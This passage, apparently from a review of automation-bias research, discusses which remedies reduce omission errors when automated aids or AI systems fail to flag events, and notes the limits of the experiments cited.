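Researchers have tested only some of these remedies on events that an aid failed to announce. Of those, only experiencing misses during training had a clear benefit. A second crew member, lessons about the two errors and the "Verify" prompt had no measurable effect on omission errors. Pilots in the accountability study also had opportunities to make omission errors. The chest X-ray study included cancers that the AI missed, but the AI explicitly labelled them normal, which is slightly different from giving no alert.

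The AIs in Vicente and Matute's and Beck's experiments also gave an answer in every case, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong output, but not whether a warning or an easier way to disagree would make anyone search for an event without being prompted. Kokje's second way of showing advice comes closer to testing this, because the AI was silent whenever it agreed with the participant, so mistakes they both made went uncorrected.

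Even the unannounced events in these experiments were not very rare. Bahner's aid missed two of 14 faults in 100 minutes, and the students faced the first miss on the day they were trained. An operator with a highly reliable aid might not face a first miss until years after training, and none of these experiments tested whether a remedy still works after that long.
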